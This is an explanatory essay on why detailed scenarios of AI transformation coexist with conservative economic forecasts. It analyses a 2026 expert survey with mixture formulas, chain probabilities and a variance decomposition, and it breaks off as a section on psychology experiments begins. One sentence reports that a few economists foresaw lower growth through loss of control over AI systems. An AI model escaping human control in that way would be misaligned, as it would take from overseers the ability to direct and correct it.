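# Why detailed scenarios of transformation coexist with conservative forecasts

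## What a scenario claims and what a forecast claims

Economists, military planners, energy companies and climate scientists study the long-term future mainly with scenarios and forecasts. A scenario describes a connected series of events through which a future could come about. A forecast estimates what will happen, usually as a number such as a growth rate, a date or a probability. The same person often produces both, and the two can seem to contradict each other. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and other experts. The typical respondent expected large advances in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030 yet forecast American economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year, not far from the recent trend. Someone who holds both views may be muddled or entirely consistent, depending on what each statement commits them to.

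A scenario commits its author to rather little. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) quotes Herman Kahn and Wiener's definition of scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show how a situation might arise step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it or help it along. Current practice adds tests of quality. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists four for a single story: it should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to conventional expectations. The stories in a set should also differ in structure. "Plausible" here means only that the events can happen, so a story with a probability of one in a thousand can pass all of these tests.

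Worldbuilding is even further from forecasting. It means describing a detailed, internally consistent future world, often from premises fixed in advance. A writer can accept the premise that fusion power is cheap by 2040 and work out what happens to cities and farms, without claiming anything about whether the premise will come true.

A set of scenarios succeeds when it includes what actually happens, as a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrates. The program generates stories from a formal model of a subject. The researchers gave it the relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed at most five events per story. It produced eight stories, which together put five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries at war. Three wars broke out among those countries by the start of 2026, and each appears at the end of one of the stories. That is good coverage, though the researchers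 ran the exercise after the wars had happened. It is not evidence of forecasting skill, because the program doesn't rank any story above another.

### Why the first scenario planners refused probabilities

The method began in the 1950s at RAND, an American defence research organisation, where Kahn, a physicist, wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end in very different outcomes, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009). Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business. Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and assumed a familiar, predictable world, but the company's long-range studies pointed to a coming shift of power from oil buyers to oil sellers. Wack recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that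 his team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios, in two families, in September 1972. One family included a disruption of oil supply in 1975, and an actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

Kahn left out probabilities because he wanted to widen the range of futures under discussion. The Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, published *The Use of Scenarios*, which includes a passage that Farber and Lakhtakia credit to him. The document warns analysts against considering only the most probable situations: "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible." A planner who ranks scenarios by likelihood will tend to drop the least likely ones, and those may be the ones that most need a plan.

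Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and it often does, but their forecasts fail at turning points, when a company most needs warning. He cited the summer of 1981, when the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack thought a scenario with a probability attached looked too much like another forecast. Millett records more practical objections from Wack's successors, who said that giving odds implies a precision nobody has, and that teams that can agree on a set of plausible scenarios can rarely agree on how likely each one is.

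Scenario planners' refusal to assign probabilities was never complete. Wack's account describes the disruption family of scenarios as the most likely outcome, and his team wrote the other family largely to show managers how much luck their existing plans required. Calling all scenarios equally plausible doesn't avoid the problem either. The operator of Britain's electricity grid described its energy scenarios that way in 2014, and Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) replied in *The Scenario Culture* that such a statement arguably endorses the view that no scenario is likelier than another. Anyone who has to divide a budget among the scenarios will then treat them as equally likely. After more than a hundred scenario projects, Millett favoured using probabilities where an organisation has the time and inclination. He found that without them, executives tend to favour the scenarios that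 suit their company's culture and their own wishes, and nobody has to explain the choice.

### Putting the stories into one number

An unconditional forecast estimates a quantity by averaging over every future the forecaster thinks possible, including futures that nobody has written down. A conditional forecast estimates the same quantity on the assumption that a stated scenario or event occurs. For example, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, model American growth under different scenarios. In the "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15 percent a year. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The 15 percent figure is conditional on the extreme scenario, so a reader can accept it and still expect growth of 2.5 percent.

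What connects the two kinds of forecast is the scenario weight, the probability that a forecaster gives to a scenario being the one that best matches the world. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the scenarios, w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, and E for the mean, the probability-weighted average. For any quantity Y, such as growth:

E(Y) = w₁ × E(Y given S₁) + w₂ × E(Y given S₂) + … + wₙ × E(Y given Sₙ)

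The unconditional mean is the sum of the scenarios' conditional means, each multiplied by that scenario's weight. Statisticians call a distribution built this way a mixture.

The formula works only if the weights add up to 100 percent and exactly one scenario counts as the true one. Real scenario sets seldom meet that condition as written. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of energy scenarios that each specify a path for the electricity price. The price will almost certainly not follow any of those paths exactly, so asking for the probability of any one of them is arguably meaningless. They mention adding a scenario for "something else" as one solution. Karger and colleagues instead asked respondents which of three descriptions would, on balance, best fit the state of AI in 2030, so that every possible future belongs to some scenario. But each scenario then covers a range of futures,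 many of them milder than its description, and a sensible conditional forecast may be milder too.

Forecasters base their weights partly on priors, meaning what they believed before the exercise, including general views on how economies, institutions and technologies behave. They also use base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Base rates are a strong guide when the past cases are comparable, but people who expect a transformation usually dispute that they are.

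Two standards apply to a forecaster's probabilities. Coherence means that the probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A forecaster whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 130 percent fails this standard, and anyone can check this immediately. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events given a 20 percent chance should occur. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and forecasts about 2050 have none yet. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe a partial substitute, Roger Cooke's method, which tests experts on past events whose outcomes they do not know. The two standards are independent, so a coherent forecaster can still be poorly calibrated.

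### Why a long story is an improbable one

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and its author thinks each step is 80 percent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent per step it is about 35 percent, and for the whole scenario to have an even chance, each step would have to be more than 93 percent likely. So an author can think each step is likely, and that the scenario is the best single guess available, but still expect that the scenario as a whole won't happen.

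One of Wack's 1972 scenarios described a future with so much oil that Shell would not need to change course. The planners nicknamed it "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries, producing countries willing to pump out their reserves as fast as consumers wanted, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces together. If there were three independent provinces, the joint chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If success in one province made success in the next likelier, say because the same drilling technique worked in both, the joint chance would be higher. It still could not exceed 30 percent, because two things together cannot be likelier than either of them alone. *Extensional Versus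 Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability.

The low probability of a chain is easy to misuse, however, because it applies to the whole story and is much weaker evidence that the ending is improbable. If the ten-step story has a probability of 11 percent, four other routes lead to the same result with 5 percent each, and no two of these five routes can both happen, the result has a probability of 31 percent. The Hudson Institute text similarly remarks that mistakes in particulars matter little for some purposes. Multiplying out the steps of a scenario shows that events will probably not follow that sequence. To show that the transformed world at the end is improbable, a critic would also have to account for the other routes.

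### A worked example: mean and median

This example puts invented numbers into the formula. A forecaster considers two possible worlds, an ordinary one and a transformed one, and gives the transformed world a probability of 14 percent. In the ordinary world, annual growth follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.4 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 0.9 and 3.9 percent. In the transformed world, annual growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 9 to 11 percent.

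The mean is 0.86 × 2.4 plus 0.14 × 10, or about 3.5 percent. The median, which growth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is only about 2.7 percent. Half of all the probability lies below the median, and all of that half comes from the ordinary world, because the transformed world contributes nothing in that range. The ordinary world holds 86 percent of the total probability, so the median is the point with 50/86, or about 58 percent, of the ordinary world's cases below it. On the ordinary world's bell curve, that point is a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.3 points, above the middle.

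If growth in the transformed world were 30 percent instead of 10, the mean would rise to about 6.3 percent, but the median would stay at 2.7 because it depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

| Weight on the transformed world | Mean growth | Median growth | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 14% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
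| 30% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| 45% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

The last column gives the value that growth has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. When transformation has a weight of 14 percent, this value is already in the range expected under transformation, while the median still looks like growth in an ordinary year. The median reaches that range only when the weight passes one half. Someone who sees only medians will therefore find it hard to distinguish a forecaster who rules transformation out from one who gives it a one in seven chance.

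Whether the mean or the median is better depends on its use. Wheatcroft and colleagues object that it may be inappropriate to model the real world as an average of several worlds, since at most one of them will occur. In the example, the mean of 3.5 percent is typical of neither world. A finance ministry still needs the mean to estimate the expected size of its tax base, but the median is more useful to someone who wants to know what an unremarkable future looks like.

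Surveys then take another median across forecasters. If seven of ten forecasters expect growth of 2.5 percent and three expect 9 percent, the median is 2.5 percent and the average is about 4.5 percent. The headline figure is the median, so it doesn't reflect the minority who expect much faster growth.

### Four sources of the gap

With two worlds, the story should raise the unconditional mean above the ordinary mean by its weight times the difference between the two worlds' means. In the example, that is 0.14 × 7.6, or about 1.1 points. If a forecaster tells a dramatic story and then gives an undramatic number, the weight is small, the difference is small, the number is not a mean, or the forecaster's judgments are mistaken.

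The simplest explanation, and a coherent one, is a low scenario weight, meaning that the writer thinks the story is possible and worth telling but improbable. With a weight of 2 percent, even the 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues would raise mean growth of 2.4 percent by only a quarter of a percentage point. Planners still have good reason to write such stories, because the case for preparing depends on the potential damage as well as the odds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by analogy with defence planners, who develop responses to a possible war without waiting for agreement on its probability.

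A forecaster may also consider the scenario likely but expect it to change the measured quantity only a little. Suppose someone thinks a technological breakthrough is as likely as not, and believes that slow adoption and scarce materials would limit its effect on growth to one percentage point. The unconditional mean is then 2.9 percent. This forecast is also coherent, whether or not its view of the economy is correct. A reader who expects a larger effect disagrees about what the technology would do, so further evidence that the technology is coming will not settle the disagreement.

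A median forecast can also hide the tail. A forecaster may assign a substantial probability to a scenario and expect it to have a large effect on growth, yet still give a conservative median without contradiction, because the median barely reflects either belief. Asking for the 90th percentile, or for the probability of growth above 8 percent, reveals these beliefs.

The remaining possibility is biased judgment, which can affect both the forecast and how likely the scenario seems. A forecaster may anchor, adjusting too little from a starting figure such as a historical average printed beside the question. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Tversky and Kahneman, made this tendency famous. Detail can also make a chain of events seem likelier than it is, as their experiments on conjunctions showed. Someone whose own step-by-step estimates multiply to 11 percent may put the scenario's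 chances at 40 percent after reading it.

Bias often makes a forecaster's answers inconsistent, which can be detected if the components of the forecast are collected separately. Suppose the forecaster in the example states conditional means of 2.4 and 10, with a weight of 14 percent on the second, and then gives an unconditional mean of 2.5. The stated components imply a mean of 3.5. A mean of 2.5 would require a weight of little more than 1 percent, about a tenth of the stated one, so at least one of the answers has to change. If the question had asked for a median, the coherent answer would have been 2.7, and few people would notice the difference between 2.7 and 2.5. A survey that collects only medians can therefore hardly catch this kind of mistake.

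A forecaster's numbers can also be coherent and still biased. If anchoring on the past lowers the weight, the conditional effect and the final number together, the three will be consistent but all too low. A forecast close to the historical average doesn't prove that the forecaster anchored on it, because starting from a base rate is sound practice and sometimes the evidence doesn't justify moving far from it. An experiment can distinguish anchoring from sound use of a base rate by directly testing whether forecasters answer differently after seeing a different starting number.

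## Economists who expected strong AI and ordinary growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected scenario weights, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts for the American economy, so a reader can check whether the three are consistent. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", of whom 27 worked at AI companies and 25 were policy researchers. They also recruited 38 superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public.

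The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, with extra prizes for the best written explanations. Most of the economists were specialists. Forty-three studied growth and technological change, 24 worked on the economics of AI, and only two came from a list of well-known economists that included every Nobel laureate. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and continent changed the results little.

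### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, cuts research projects from years to months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory, and AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

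These descriptions cover what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. An ability counts only if a system can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions included a reminder that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems could all delay its use. A respondent could therefore be certain that the rapid scenario would happen and still expect most offices in 2030 to run much as before.

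For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge it the best overall match to AI at the end of 2030. They then forecast average annual growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049, both under each scenario and unconditionally. The table gives each group's average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| Group | Quantity | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
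|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Weight | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| | Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| | Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | Weight | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | |
| | Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| | Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | Weight | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | |
| | Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
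| | Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

On average, economists gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their median growth forecast was barely above the 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a probability only two percentage points higher than economists did.

The economists' forecast is less conservative than a comparison with recent history suggests. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts from government agencies, international organisations and private firms. For 2025 to 2029, eight of the nine put annual growth between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Only two covered the late 2040s, with growth of 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists expect 2.5 percent in that period, about a percentage point more. They also expect growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain,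 to rise from about 1 percent a year now to 1.5 percent by 2050. That increase is roughly as large as the one that came with the information technology boom of the late 1990s.

### The components nearly add up

With the economists' weights and their medians for 2025 to 2029, the mixture formula gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47 percent

The economists' stated unconditional forecast is 2.5 percent. For 2045 to 2049, the same calculation gives about 2.6 percent, compared with a stated forecast of 2.5 percent. For superforecasters, it gives 2.6 percent in both periods, also compared with a stated 2.5 percent. As groups, economists and superforecasters gave unconditional forecasts close to what their own scenarios imply.

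The formula holds for means, though, and these figures are medians. The difference matters little for the economists' nearer forecast. Their median 10th percentile was 1.0 percent and their median 90th percentile was 4.0, equally far from 2.5, and the mean and median of a symmetrical distribution are the same. It may matter more for the AI experts, whose components imply growth of about 2.8 percent for 2025 to 2029 and 3.7 percent for 2045 to 2049, well above their stated 2.5 and 3.0. Many of them may have seen a small chance of very high growth, which raises the mean more than the median, or some may have given inconsistent answers. We can't tell which from group medians, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on another.

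The researchers also checked whether each person's weights added up to 100 percent and whether the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. They invited people who failed a check to revise. If someone did not revise, the researchers kept or dropped the forecast depending on which check it had failed. The group results hardly changed, so the near-agreement of the economists' medians is not just a product of these revisions, though it does come from people who had a chance to correct their mistakes.

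The low weight the economists gave the rapid scenario can explain only part of the gap between that dramatic scenario and their modest growth forecast. Even if they had been certain of the rapid scenario, their forecast would have been just 3.3 percent. With weights of 10, 40 and 50 percent on slow, moderate and rapid progress, the formula gives 2.9 percent. News of faster AI progress should therefore change these forecasts only slightly. A later survey supports this, although its respondents were different people. In February 2026, the median economist on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by some of the same researchers, gave the rapid scenario 20 percent instead of 10 and still forecast growth of 2.5 percent.

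The conditional effect matters far more. If the economists had kept their weights but expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the weighted sum would have been about 6.2 percent. Their median forecast might still have stayed below 3 percent, as in the earlier example with the same weight, but their 90th percentile would have risen far into double digits. They put it at 4.0 percent overall and 5.5 percent within the rapid scenario. So the typical economist in this survey gave little probability to explosive growth, even in the rapid scenario. Most thought AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2030 and add about one percentage point to growth.

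### Why so little growth from so much AI

Timing partly explains the nearer-term forecast. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the 2025 to 2029 growth forecast ends. If growth stays at 2.4 percent for the first three of those years, it has to accelerate sharply, to about 4.65 percent in the last two, to reach the 3.3 percent average in the economists' rapid forecast.

In their written explanations, the economists most often argued that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which arrived decades before they measurably affected productivity. Firms have to reorganise before a general-purpose technology raises their productivity, and in some sectors human labour remains the bottleneck. Their forecasts of AI use fit this argument. The median economist expected workers to use generative AI in 10 percent of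 working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. Even if the rapid scenario came true, the median forecast was only 24 percent.

Economists also often cited physical constraints. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and chips are scarce. Several economists noted that spending on this equipment would raise output without raising total factor productivity, because producing more by using more capital is not a gain in efficiency. Others listed forces that would slow growth whatever AI could do, including an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

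A few economists also thought that very capable AI could reduce growth through mass withdrawal from work, social unrest, war or loss of control over AI systems. Such outcomes widen the range of forecasts in both directions. For growth in 2045 to 2049 under the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th percentile was 1.0 percent and their median 90th percentile was 7.0 percent.

These arguments are stronger for 2029 than for 2049. Slow adoption delays growth but does not prevent it, and by the late 2040s the capabilities in the rapid scenario would be almost two decades old. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050 in that scenario, yet forecast growth of only 3.5 percent. A period of faster growth may have ended by then. One economist in the survey argued that growth would be highest while industries were adopting AI and would fall once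 they had made the easy gains. The survey did not cover 2030 to 2044, so a boom in those years would not appear in either forecast.

Karger and colleagues filled in the missing years with a straight line between the two forecasts, which puts real GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25 percent more than the $43.7 trillion of the unconditional forecast. A simple calculation shows how modest that is. If an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over a fifth of the work while the people who did it move to the remaining four fifths, output can rise by a quarter. If machines take over nine tenths of the work, output can rise tenfold, or about 12 percent a year for twenty years. The calculation assumes that machines are cheap and that displaced workers find other jobs, and the unconditional forecast already includes some automation. Even so, bottlenecks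 justify the economists' figure only if AI takes over a small part of the work it can do.

### The argument for explosive growth

How strongly history counts against fast growth depends on how far back one looks. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that the growth of world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000. He argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can build more machines whenever it has more output to invest.

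In a standard production function, output equals A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and labour stays fixed, output rises by only 26 percent, and each further round of investment adds less. If machines can do the work of people, investment can double K and L together, and output doubles too. If some of that output also pays for research that raises A, output more than doubles, and each doubling takes less time than the last until something else runs short, such as energy, raw materials or people for the work that still needs them.

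Formal models that include this mechanism predict very high growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of AI's effect, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. With its default settings, GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, predicts 30 percent growth in world output by 2035. Some people at AI companies expect similar figures. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

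A high growth forecast from a model is conditional on the model's assumptions, as the people who build these models know. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. He expects growth of that kind to take longer and allows that the model may be wrong. Like the economists, he distinguishes between what would happen under a model's assumptions and what he expects to happen, but the effect in his model is much larger.

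The economists' objections affect different parts of this argument. Slow construction of power plants limits how fast K can grow, but does not stop the loop from operating later. An ageing population matters less if machines can replace workers, since labour is then no longer scarce. The most serious objection is that some essential work will continue to need people, because output then depends on how much of that work they can do. It is unclear whether the rapid scenario leaves much work of this kind, since its AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks but not necessarily all of them.

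### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks estimates vary mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and much less because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services.

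The assumptions in Cunningham's list give him some support. The lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, starts from the 20 percent of tasks that earlier researchers had judged exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that machines eventually do everything. Economists using the same growth theory could reach either result. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) also traces the spread of forecasts to a few assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already test.

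Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of growth forecasts into parts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how spread out a set of numbers is. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took each respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for unconditional growth and for growth in the rapid scenario, and fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
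2. They had no such percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and calculated what each respondent's other answers implied about growth in the combined scenario.
3. They pooled the curves, as if somebody drew a scenario at random, then a forecaster, and then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve.
4. They divided the variance of those growth rates according to where it arose.

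For the economists, the result was as follows.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario weights | 0.3% | 0.3% |

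By far the largest part of the variance in growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for less, and nearly all of it concerns growth within a scenario. Disagreement about growth within scenarios makes up 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are makes up 0.3 percent. Since the pooled standard deviation for 2025 to 2029 is about 1.5 percentage points, these shares correspond to spreads in growth of about 0.6 points and less than 0.1 points. Karger and colleagues infer that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy and much less about whether it will arrive.

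### What the variance shares can and cannot show

The small share for scenario weights does not mean that the economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For the slow scenario, the corresponding figures were 16.8 and 60 percent. These differences contribute little because of how the method measures them. In this decomposition, the variance that comes from disagreement about weights is:

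(gap in mean growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the forecasters' weights)

The published shares imply a gap of about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the combined one, and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the weights. Multiplying the gap by the standard deviation (1 × 0.08) gives the spread of less than 0.1 points. If the economists had expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the gap would have been almost 28 points, and the same disagreement about weights would have spread the forecasts by more than two points, over three times the 0.6 points that now come from disagreement about effects. Disagreement about AI progress can hardly affect the forecasts when everyone expects AI to change growth only slightly.

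In an invented example in the study's appendix, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent probability and expects 8 percent growth in it, while another gives it 10 percent and expects 6 percent growth. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities then accounts for about 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios for about 3 percent. Effects this large reverse the ranking found among the real economists, for whom disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounted for more of the variance.

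Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that some disagreement about AI counts as disagreement about economics. One economist might give slow progress a 60 percent chance and moderate progress 30 percent, while another gives them 17 and 65 percent. If both accept the survey's median growth forecasts of 2.0 percent for slow progress and 2.6 percent for moderate, the first expects 2.2 percent growth in the combined scenario and the second expects 2.5 percent. These forecasts differ only because the two economists disagree about AI. About two thirds of the 16.1 percent arises within the combined scenario, though differences of this kind probably explain only a small part of it.

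Respondents could also interpret the scenarios differently. Each scenario covers programming, research, writing and robotics, and AI may advance at different speeds in these areas. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that just meets the description while another imagines AI that far exceeds it. Their growth forecasts would then assume different technology. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because the respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

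To stop a few extreme answers from dominating, the researchers capped the growth distributions at 10 percent, so a forecast of 30 percent counted as 10. The cap mattered most for the AI experts, a quarter of whom expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario came true. It reduces both kinds of disagreement, so it does not obviously favour either side, but it removes much of the dispute between ordinary and explosive growth from the calculation.

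The method also requires coherent answers, which some respondents did not give. For example, a forecaster might give the rapid scenario a 25 percent chance, expect 6 percent growth in it, and expect 3 percent growth overall with a standard deviation of 1.2. Growth in the other scenarios must then average 2 percent. The gap between 2 and 6 percent alone produces a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 4², or 3, but the forecaster's overall distribution has a variance of only 1.44. No distribution for the other scenarios can reconcile these answers, so the researchers had to exclude such respondents.

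In their main text, Karger and colleagues put the share of incoherent distributions among economists at 11 to 21 percent, depending on the question. Their appendix gives lower figures for economists, from 5.7 to 15.6 percent. For growth in 2025 to 2029, it shows 7 percent for economists, 22 percent for the AI experts and 38 percent for the public. Some of these cases may come from fitting a bell curve to a forecast with a different shape. The rest are people whose overall forecasts did not reflect their belief in rapid AI. Anyone studying how people combine dramatic scenarios with conservative numbers would want to examine these respondents, but the variance shares exclude them.

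Even with these problems, the economists' raw answers support a weaker version of the study's conclusion. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median weight forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. AI experts disagreed widely about growth in the same scenario, with the middle half of their forecasts for the late 2040s running from 3.1 to 10 percent. So people who accept the same description of AI can expect very different rates of growth.

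This finding is compatible with much of what Cunningham says, because the two comparisons involve different people. He compared published models, whose builders had chosen different assumptions about what AI can do. The survey gave everyone the same three descriptions, which removes much of that difference. But disagreement about AI alone does not easily account for the gap that remains. When asked to assume rapid progress, the economists forecast growth of 3.3 percent, while GATE, an explosive-growth model, predicts 12 percent when AI has automated just 40 percent of tasks.

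### A dissenting superforecaster

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) is a detailed reply by a blogger who took part in the survey as a superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the survey with academic partners. The blogger reports answering equivalent questions in the February panel, giving a 3 percent probability to slow progress, 48 percent to moderate and 49 percent to rapid. The blogger's median forecast for American growth between 2030 and 2050 was 32 percent a year, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent. Superforecasters as a group had forecast 2.5 percent.

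Bayesian Investor largely agrees with the study that disagreement over growth in the nearer forecast comes mostly from different views of how quickly AI will spread. For the longer forecast, Bayesian Investor rejects the separation between what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it. Past technologies spread slowly because existing companies had to retrain staff and reorganise, but highly capable AI could staff new companies that never needed to reorganise, and these could drive the older ones out of business. Forecasters who accept this argument would expect adoption to speed up as capabilities improve, unlike those who rely on the history of electrification. The scenarios made little difference to Bayesian Investor's own forecast for 2050 because it has machines replacing most human labour during the 2030s even under moderate progress, only a couple of years later than under faster progress.

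One confident forecaster is weak evidence about growth, and the blogger was the most extreme superforecaster in the survey on the chance of rapid progress. The reply's point about who took part applies more widely. The organisers listed 2,209 invitations to people in the AI industry before removing duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Employees who expect their work to transform the economy within a few years may have been the least willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire. But the survey may also have attracted people with strong views about AI. With about one in seventy taking part, nobody can tell whether the AI experts' medians represent their profession.

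### The history shown on the screen

The survey displayed past values prominently beside its questions. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored too heavily on these values, which would help explain why their forecasts are so far below those of some people in the industry. Bayesian Investor also blames relying too much on the most visible base rates.

Some of the answers fit this suspicion. Recent growth was 2.4 percent, and all four groups' median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.4 or 2.5 percent, with the public's at 2.4. Few members of the public could estimate American growth to a tenth of a percentage point on their own, so many of them probably started from the figure on the screen. Superforecasters most often gave historical growth trends as the main reason for their forecasts, and no other group ranked those trends as high.

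The near-coherence of the economists' answers does not show whether they adjusted a little from 2.4 percent or carefully weighed the obstacles to adoption. The written explanations suggest that at least some economists thought carefully, since they give specific mechanisms and compare AI with earlier technologies. But people can also find good reasons for a number after settling on it, and the survey had no comparison group that forecast growth without seeing the historical data.

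## Experiments on scenarios, anchors and probability judgments

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments with the comparison groups that the economists' survey lacked. They randomly assign people to versions of a question that differ in one feature, such as an added detail or a starting number, and compare the answers. People tend to give events a higher probability when a plausible story includes them, and to make estimates close to a starting number they have been given.

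### An added cause can make an outcome seem likelier

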